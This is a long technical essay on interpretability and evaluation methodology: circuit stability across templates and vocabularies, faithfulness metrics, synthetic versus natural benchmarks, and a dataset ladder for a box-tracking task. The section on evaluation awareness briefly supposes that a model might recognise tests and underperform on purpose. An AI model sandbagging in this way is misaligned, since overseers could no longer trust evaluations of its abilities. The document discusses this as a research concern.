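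The circuit does well because researchers test it with a knockout that replaces the activity of every path outside the circuit with an average. In this circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a path to the heads that detect repeated names. When "Mary" is repeated too, those heads receive average activity instead of information about the second "Mary", so they detect only that "John" is repeated. The later heads then suppress "John", and the circuit outputs "Mary", the correct answer. In the whole model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary".

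When Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits, they found the same 26 heads and all 110 of the old connections, plus 10 more connections for the double prompts and 20 more for the triple ones. The old connections therefore make up 92% of the double-prompt circuit (110 of 120) and 85% of the triple-prompt circuit (110 of 130). Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the team started from the old circuit and added paths to it. But they also measured the effects of the model's other heads and found none worth adding. The new circuits reach a little under 80% of the model's logit difference.

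The circuit still used the same heads after the wording changed, but the rule meant to describe them no longer held. The model also does better when Mary comes first, and one early head attends mostly to the name that appears first in the text.

### How much circuits overlap by chance

Most studies compare circuits by their Jaccard overlap:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

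The original IOI circuit and the one for double prompts share 110 of their 120 distinct connections, so their overlap is 110/120, or 0.92. The overlap falls quickly as circuits share fewer connections: two circuits with 100 connections each that share 50 have 150 distinct connections, which gives an overlap of 0.33. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's connections have an expected overlap of about 0.03, compared with about 0.18 if each contains 30%.

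Rewording matters only if it changes the circuit more than a new sample of similar items does. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured both effects in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset and searched for a circuit in each. The circuits' average overlap was 0.561 across these samples and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, so paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did. The two averages may not cover the same tasks, because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

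Some of the reported instability came from circuits that failed to reproduce the model's answers. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the search returned circuits of 3 to 12 connections, whose answers differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of the prompts. Low overlap between such circuits is poor evidence about how the model does the task.

The kind of rewording also matters. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied prompts that ask a model to rate something. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data. In one case, the circuits before and after rewording overlapped by 74.9%, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits from two halves of the same data. Also renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 points.

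### Different templates, different circuits?

Two studies from June 2026 reached conclusions that seem contradictory. In the first, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tried to separate the effect of wording from the instability of the circuit search.

They began by improving the search. EAP-IG, the method that did best in the MIB benchmark, multiplies the total change in a connection's activity by the output's average sensitivity over several steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change and the sensitivity within each step and then adds up the results. An example from their proof shows why this can matter:

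| | Change in activity at each step | Sensitivity at each step | Real effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Connection B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 3 × 1/3 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

EAP-IG ranks A first, although B has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues searched for circuits in four samples of 1,000 items from the same template. The circuits that CEAP found overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

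Wu and colleagues then took 1,000 prompts for each task, written in different templates, and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for every prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on the IOI task. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the task can take countless forms.

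Part of this difference may come from the design of the prompt pairs. One pair contrasts "The teachers the parent" with "The teachers the parents". Only the last word differs, so no attention head has to carry the difference from an earlier position. Another pair contrasts "The senators like to watch television shows and" with "The senator likes to watch television shows and", where attention heads have to carry the noun's number to the end of the prompt. A search that looks for differences between the two prompts in a pair will therefore find different components for the two pairs, even if the model then chooses the verb in the same way.

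Wu and colleagues also swapped the circuits for these two prompts, which had an overlap of 0.13. The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

| Prompt | Whole model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The circuit from the short prompt works fairly well on the long one, but the reverse swap fails, with a score of −0.22. The table doesn't support Wu and colleagues' claim that the circuit pushes the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. Everything outside the circuit keeps its activity from the corrupted prompt, which favours the other verb form, so a circuit that did nothing would probably score below zero too. They don't give the score for the corrupted prompt, which is needed to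 check their claim.

The hope was that sparse models, trained with most of their weights at zero, might use one circuit for all templates. The circuits for different templates did overlap more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks.

### The same task with rarer words

The second study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), kept the task fixed and changed only the vocabulary. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten filler words, and then the first five words again. It should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of Pythia, a family of open models, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed words from all the bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran the ACDC search 75 times, using three draws of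 new items for each of the five conditions in each of five models.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

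Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. But the circuits work almost as well on the other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization. Someone who compared only the connections could wrongly conclude that the model has special circuits for rare words.

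They also looked for a core of connections shared across conditions. The connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Those that appeared in all five recovered only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. The researchers attribute this to the model having several routes for the same information. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so tiny differences in the data determine which route remains. About 90% of the connections found in only one condition turned up in just one of that condition's three draws, which supports this explanation.

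The averages obscure a larger difference in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the circuits for rare words were bigger, and so included most of what the others needed. If that plausible explanation is right, a circuit found with common words can miss connections that matter for rare ones.

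In another test, they copied the model's state at the last word from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the swap worked best in later layers, where the state may already contain the answer.

### Keeping components or keeping connections

Researchers can test a circuit at the edge level or the source level, and the choice can completely change the result. Suppose a search selects the connection from head A to head B, but not those from A to C and D. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connection from A to B, while source-level evaluation keeps all of A's outgoing connections, including those to C and D.

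The strict core in Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of about 12% when evaluated at edge level and 97% at source level. Across the five models, the gap between the two levels ranged from 22 to 85 percentage points. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete. It is still reasonable for claims only about which heads matter, but claims about how the heads are connected need the edge-level test.

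### A control with two real mechanisms

If every circuit transfers, the test might be unable to detect a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue word, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy what followed it. After the other cue, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

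Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. The researchers found this before searching for circuits, so they already knew that the two rules relied on different parts of those six models.

The same search and transfer test then detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between draws. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and their accuracy on the other rule was 57.7%. The score compares the right answer with the answer under the other rule, so guessing gives 50%. The test can evidently detect two clearly separate mechanisms in a tiny model, but it might miss a subtler difference in a large one.

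### Do the two conclusions conflict?

The findings are compatible. New vocabulary leaves each word's position and role unchanged, so the model can carry out the same steps. It needs different steps when a new template moves the subject from the end of the sentence to the beginning.

Both studies tested subject-verb agreement, which makes them useful to compare. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on short prompts in which a second noun stands between the subject and the verb. They varied how common the nouns were, and circuits did only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points better on their own frequency band than on others. Wu and colleagues varied the sentence pattern and found two groups of circuits with almost nothing in common.

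Wu and colleagues infer different mechanisms mainly from low overlap between circuits, but the Pythia circuits were nearly interchangeable at an overlap of 0.37. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap, which is lower than both that figure and the 0.21 in the control with two real mechanisms. However, their circuits came from single prompts and a different search method, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Their conclusion is plausible for subject-verb agreement, but not yet established.

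### Running each circuit on every template

Running each template's circuit on every other template would settle whether the low overlap between the two agreement groups is another artifact. If circuits from each group work on the other group's sentences, it is. If they fail in both directions, the model probably handles the two groups differently.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this experiment on four other tasks. One resembles the box dataset. Each prompt lists which object is in which box, as in "The key is in box D", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box D contains the". The researchers wrote 32 variants that differed in sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs across three models. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit from one variant did worse on a second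 variant than the second variant's own circuit, by more than chance variation would explain.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits for completing a repeated sequence always transferred, which fits the Pythia results, since Bayat Makou and colleagues used nearly the same task. The other tasks give some support to Wu and colleagues, but complete failures were rare, and most pairs transferred in only one direction. Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations for one-way transfer: one variant may need everything the other needs plus something extra, or two different mechanisms may share some parts.

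Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one direction and 0.45 for those that worked in neither.

In the box task, the circuit depended even on the object's position in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A study that always asked about the first object would have found a circuit for only part of the skill.

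Pooling all the templates doesn't solve this problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box items in equal parts and searched for a single circuit:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit has high faithfulness, but 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it combines two mechanisms. High faithfulness on a mixture of templates therefore can't show that the model handles them all in the same way.

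The definition of transfer can also decide the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a version of their copying task without the ten filler words, using Pythia-160M:

| Circuit found on | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Items without filler | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Items with filler | 88.9% | 92.4% |

They compared each circuit's own scores, along the rows, and reported a transfer of 96.7%. If we compare scores down the columns, as Rai and colleagues do, the circuit found without filler scores 12 points lower on items with filler than the circuit found on those items. Both calculations are correct, but the column comparison is better for deciding whether one circuit can replace another, because it tests both circuits on the same items.

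### A procedure for the box dataset

For the box stories, a researcher could compare two ways of moving the apple: "moves the apple to the red box" and "tips everything in the blue box into the red box".

1. Write prompt pairs for each wording that change the same piece of information. If the pairs differ in what they change, the circuits may differ for that reason alone.
2. Search for a circuit in each wording separately, using at least three fresh draws of items. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend five for models with a billion parameters or more. Keep the connections that appear in most draws, and make the circuits for the two wordings the same size.
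3. Run every circuit on new stories in every wording, keeping only the selected connections. Include a circuit for an unrelated task, which should fail.
4. Check what the knockout removes. If it hides a distracting box from the circuit, the circuit may do better than the whole model, as in the IOI prompts with two Marys.
5. Repeat the comparison with common and rare object names.

Faithfulness should be the circuit's total effect over all the stories divided by the whole model's total effect, not an average of each story's ratio. Suppose the whole model's effect is 3 on one story and 0.01 on another, while the circuit's is 2.7 and 0.2. The separate ratios are 0.9 and 20, which average about 10. The ratio of the totals is 2.9/3.01, or 0.96. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on single prompts mostly come from dividing by a tiny number, as in the second story.

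Here is an illustrative result:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on "moves" stories | Faithfulness on "tips" stories |
|---|---|---|
| "Moves", first draw | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| "Moves", second draw | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| "Tips", first draw | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| "Tips", second draw | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Addition | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On "tips" stories, the "moves" circuits fall almost 0.5 short, while repeat draws differ by only 0.02. But the "tips" circuits do nearly as well as the "moves" circuits on "moves" stories. This suggests that tipping requires an extra step, probably because the sentence doesn't mention the apple and the model has to infer that it was in the blue box. The researcher could report the "tips" circuit as one that handles both wordings and look for the extra step among the connections that the "moves" circuits lack.

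## Comparing synthetic results with natural data

Even a circuit that works for every template has only been shown to work on generated text. Most people care more about natural text, such as a warehouse log or a student's question to a university website. Researchers check whether results carry over by testing the same models on both kinds of data and comparing the scores, and sometimes the model components involved.

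Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* that natural documents cost a lot to collect and label. Natural data also has the problems that lead researchers to generate items instead, such as leaked answers and questions that mix several skills. Generated items avoid these problems, but the programmer decides how common each kind of item is, so only natural data can show what people actually ask and how often.

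### Why small artificial tasks can be more informative

The best case for synthetic data comes from research on model design. *Physics of Language Models* describes the usual experiment at universities, which trains models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Training the same design again with different random starting values can change its benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, while the designs themselves differ by only 1 or 2. Suppose that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points and that one design is truly 1 point better. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each design needs

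2 × (2 / 0.5)² = 32 training runs

which few university groups could afford.

Generated tasks can make the differences much larger. In one of the paper's five tasks, the model gets a shuffled list of links ("A leads to F", "F leads to C") and has to name the point that comes k links after a given one, without writing out the steps. A design called gated linear attention could follow only one link, but it could follow four with extra layers that mix information between neighbouring tokens.

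Training on ordinary text partly confirmed this result. The extra layers again helped gated linear attention, bringing it level with Mamba2, a stronger design. But every model of this size trained on ordinary text failed even at two-step reasoning, so the check couldn't show whether the ability to follow four links matters in practice.

### How a synthetic test can favour the wrong system

A controlled test is useful only if it contains the difficulties that matter in use. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) reports a case where a test lacked them. The study compared three search systems for a chatbot being developed for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot searches the faculty's web pages and documents before it answers. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 test questions from the documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently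 needed answered.

The generated questions had 15.7 words on average and the students' questions 6.8. Gemini Notebook wrote full sentences about the conditions for registering for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?". This is how often each system put the right page among its first five results:

| Search system | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
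|---|---|---|---|
| Matches meaning (ChromaDB) | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Matches meaning (Qdrant) | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Matches meaning and exact keywords (Qdrant) | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The third system did best on the generated questions, but it also had the largest drop and lost its lead on the students' questions. Long questions contain many more keywords to match than short ones. The difference in size between the two sets doesn't explain the drop, because the third system never scored below 82.4% in 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions.

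Kucia and Gawlik's claim that the ranking reverses is too strong. Only 165 of the students' questions had a page that answered them, so the difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is three questions. 165 questions are also too few to rule out a small benefit from keywords. But anyone relying on the generated questions would have chosen a system that takes eight times as long as the fastest one, with no sign that it helps students.

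A program that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages would score 54.5% on the students' questions, the same as the best of the three systems. This is because students often ask about the same things, and the academic calendar alone answers a quarter of their questions. No single page answered the other 157 questions, often because they needed live or personal information. Gemini Notebook wrote every question from a document, so its questions can't be used to test whether the chatbot recognises what it can't answer.

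The students may have written unusually short questions because they were filling in a survey. The researchers also used Gemini Notebook with its default settings, and a generator instructed to write short questions about popular pages might have matched the students' questions much more closely. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions, which would be enough to reveal such large differences in length and topic.

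### What correlations between tests show

Comparing many models can show whether synthetic tests generally rank them correctly. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 models on inputs of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The most common synthetic test for long inputs is the needle in a haystack, which hides a sentence in unrelated essays and asks the model to find it. The realistic tasks included answering questions about novels, summarising legal documents and ranking search results by relevance. No synthetic task had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with the realistic ones.

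Rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the distances between their scores. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The result is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Models that tie share the average of their ranks, and the researcher then calculates an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

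Ties are common when a test is too easy. These are the scores of seven of the models at 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Needle in a haystack | Ranking search results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 24.5 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 0.0 |

The rank correlation for these seven models is only 0.13. Much of the disagreement comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did best at ranking but often missed the needle. Even if it had scored 100 on both tests, the correlation would be only 0.61. The two tests would then never rank two models in opposite orders, but six of the seven models would tie on the needle test. A low correlation can therefore mean that a test is too easy, rather than that it measures a different skill.

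Yen and colleagues found that scores on harder synthetic tests correlated better with scores on realistic ones. One test from RULER, a collection of synthetic long-text tasks, surrounds the needle with similar sentences, which spread the models' scores over the whole range. The figure of 0.8 is also weaker evidence against synthetic tests than it seems, because some of the realistic tasks correlated poorly with each other. Scores on answering with citations, for instance, correlated poorly with scores on most other tasks.

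Harder tests can become too easy as models improve. *CoPE* (2026) compares methods for extending the length of text that a model can handle. All the methods scored almost perfectly on RULER's test with similar sentences at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, but they differed clearly on realistic tasks. A generator can usually restore the differences by making the test harder. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on some of the easier settings, but scores fell sharply as the difficulty rose.

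Newer synthetic tests have reached higher correlations. Yang and colleagues hid invented biographies among other invented biographies, and compared the results with HELMET. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, hid questions next to unique markers in long documents. The model had to find the right marker and answer its question, and harder versions required it to combine several answers. They compared the scores with the average of three realistic tests. The last column gives a rough 95% range, calculated from the number of models:

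| Synthetic test | Models | Correlation with realistic tests | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 12 | 0.85 | 0.55 to 0.96 |
| RULER | 12 | 0.56 | −0.02 to 0.86 |
| Markers, finding one | 11 | 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| Markers, logical conditions | 11 | 0.77 | 0.32 to 0.94 |
| GSM-infinite | 11 | 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.92 |
| OOLONG-synth | 11 | 0.17 | −0.48 to 0.70 |

Scores on the marker test for a single question ranged from 5% to 74%, so the test was far from too easy, which probably helped the correlation. But the uncertainty ranges are wide, so it isn't certain that the biographies predict realistic scores better than RULER does. Xiao and colleagues' models were also all Qwen models or based on them, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so part of the 0.95 correlation may reflect model size. Comparing models of about the same size would show how much of the correlation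 remains.

Training one model on synthetic data gives better evidence of a shared skill than comparing different models. Xiao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 of their synthetic items, and its average score on six other long-text tests rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. One of the six tests comes from RULER, so not all of them are realistic. The training may also have taught the model to cope with long inputs in general.

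### When the same heads give different scores

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) showed in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* that a model can use the same attention heads to find information in generated and natural text, yet do better on one than the other. They trained copies of Llama-3-8B, each on different data, to handle inputs of 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000, changing only the attention heads.

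The generated data varied in two ways. The facts to be found had either real names or four-character strings, and the text around them was either varied paragraphs or a few sentences repeated over and over ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."). A symbolic version had no sentences at all, only keys and values to look up. Every copy then took the same tests with natural text. These are the F1 scores on two of them:

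| Training data | Finding one fact | Combining three facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Artificial names, repeated sentences | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Artificial names, varied text | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Real names, repeated sentences | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Real names, varied text | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Natural data | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Training on natural data gave the best results on both tests, by a wide margin on the first. But making generated data more realistic did not reliably help. For finding one fact, the most realistic generated set made the model perform worse than it did with no training. On a third test, identifying which documents support a statement, the best generated set came close to natural data (0.79 against 0.81).

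Zhao and colleagues then looked for retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy relevant text from the input into the answer. They gave each head a score:

retrieval score = answer tokens that the head attends to most as the model writes them / all tokens in the answer

A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above zero. For finding one fact, the copy of the model trained on natural data had 157 retrieval heads. The copy trained on the best synthetic dataset had 154, which included 80% of the 157. A random set of 154 of the model's 1,024 heads would include only about 15% of the 157. Some overlap was expected, because all the copies started from the same model, which already had retrieval heads.

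Despite this overlap, one copy scored 0.83 and the other 0.49. How Zhao and colleagues identified the heads explains part of the gap. They tested each copy on its own kind of data, so a head could count as a retrieval head because it finds artificial names, even if it often misses real ones. A head also depends on the information earlier layers add to the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on generated data changes this information, so the retrieval heads learn to use signals that natural text doesn't produce in the same form.

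They tested whether the shared heads were doing their job badly. Both copies read the same natural question, and the researchers copied the activity of some heads from the copy trained on natural data into the other one:

| Training data of the patched copy | No patching | Shared heads | Heads found only with natural data | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial names, varied text | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
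| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The large gain in the second row suggests that symbolic training found many of the right heads but didn't train them well. The first row is less clear, because the heads the two copies didn't share helped just as much. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment and trained the MLP layers too, patching the shared heads of the symbolic copy lowered its score from 0.46 to 0.33. So the explanation may hold only when only the attention heads are trained.

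Overlap between heads also did not reliably predict scores. Across the training sets, the rank correlation between a copy's score and its share of the natural-data heads was 1.00 for citing documents and 0.75 for combining three facts, but 0.22 for finding one fact. A researcher who finds the same heads with synthetic and natural items therefore still has to compare the scores.

### Can models tell that they are taking a test?

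Scores on test items might also differ from performance in ordinary use because the model recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 ordinary uses and asked them which were tests. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

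Models' apparent ability to tell tests from ordinary use may come partly from the data. In one experiment, differences in which model wrote the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. All the models in the experiment, regardless of developer, rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use. A researcher who took ordinary transcripts from one model and tests from another could therefore conclude that a model recognizes tests when it is only recognizing a writing style.

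The models' internal activity also provides evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in each of six models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But this doesn't show that the models use the information. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that a model's ability to detect tests and its behaviour in them can diverge substantially.

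Synthetic skill items, such as stories about apples and coloured boxes, are probably easy to recognise as tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a list of clues that models mention in their reasoning, including artificial names and well-known benchmarks such as GSM8K.

Little is known about how much skill scores change when a model recognises that it is being tested. It could try harder, or it could underperform on purpose, which is a greater concern in tests of dangerous abilities than in simple word problems. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), exam-like wording made GPT-OSS-20B write longer reasoning on maths problems but did not consistently improve its accuracy. This result comes from one small model from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

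*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the task from clues in its surroundings. If people ask for the same tasks in ordinary use, the clues in the task will also appear there, so the test can still represent ordinary use. For the box dataset, the researcher can at least check the effect of the surroundings by introducing the same story as a reasoning test in half of the prompts and as a message from somebody looking for an apple in the other half. Each introduction needs several versions, because any single wording could affect the score for other reasons. If accuracy is about the same for both introductions, recognising an exam-like introduction makes little difference to this skill.

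### A ladder from symbols to natural text

A direct comparison between box stories and real documents would change everything at once. A ladder of datasets changes one feature at a time, so a drop in accuracy has fewer possible causes:

| Step | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point: symbols only | "apple = red; apple → blue; apple = ?" |
| 2 | Sentences from templates | "The apple is in the red box. Ann moves the apple to the blue box." |
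| 3 | Freer wording | "Ann fished the apple out and dropped it in the blue one." |
| 4 | More text, about something else | The same story with paragraphs about the weather |
| 5 | The content of the added text | Paragraphs of the same length about other objects that people move |
| 6 | The wording of the question | "where's the apple" |
| 7 | The events | Objects and moves from a real stock record |
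| 8 | The documents and questions | Emails between warehouse staff, with questions that they asked |

The first six steps use the same events in the same order, so each story has a counterpart at every step. Separating steps 4 and 5 matters because length and content can both lower scores. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) inserted extra text between the evidence and the question. All five models scored lower, even when they could repeat the evidence word for word.

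Yang and colleagues instead varied the surrounding text, hiding the same biographies in essays or among other biographies. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that can read very long texts. It scored 7.9 points lower among biographies than in essays on the simplest task, and 28.3 and 88.9 points lower on harder ones. They conclude that a biography stands out in an essay, which gives the model a shortcut. That is probably right, but the other biographies also contain many similar facts that the model could confuse with the correct one. Using surrounding biographies that never mention the kind of fact in the question could separate the two effects.

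The researcher should compare neighbouring steps story by story. If n is the number of stories, "lost" the number that the model gets right at the lower step but wrong at the higher one, and "gained" the reverse, then

drop = (lost − gained) / n

standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n

If a model loses 72 correct answers and gains 16 across 400 stories, its accuracy drops by 14 points, with a standard error of 2.2. If many stories share a template, the researcher should average the drops within each template before computing the standard error.

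Here is an illustrative result:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 78% | 77% | 86% | 55% |

The first large drop in accuracy comes at step 5, when other objects start to move. To find out why, the researcher can add the same moves to the symbolic version. If accuracy falls by about 14 points there too, the model has trouble tracking many objects separately, which is part of the skill. If accuracy hardly falls, the model has trouble only when the moves are described in ordinary sentences.

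The rise at step 7 may come from the mix of items. Suppose the model scores 90% when an object moves once and 64% when it moves four times. If both kinds are equally common, it scores 77%, but if 85% of the objects in the stock record move only once, it scores about 86%. Before concluding that real events are easier, the researcher should give the generated stories the same mix as the stock record.

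The drop at step 8 has many possible causes, including wrong answers in the key and questions that the documents don't answer. Two people can independently answer 100 of the questions to see how many have a clear answer. The researcher can then simplify the natural items, for example by cutting irrelevant emails from the documents or rewriting vague questions in full. If rewriting the questions raises accuracy from 55% to 75%, most of the drop came from how people word their questions. The researcher should also test the model without the documents, because some of the answers may be in its training data.

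Stories work best with enough moves to keep every model's score below about 90%, so that the lower steps aren't too easy.

Researchers can use the same ladder to test components. They find the heads that matter at step 2, then remove them at each later step and compare the damage with that from removing random heads. If removing them at step 5 does no more damage than removing random heads, the model probably finds the object in another way at that step. If removing them still does much more damage even though the model's accuracy has fallen, the heads are still involved, and researchers can look for the problem in the information that reaches them.
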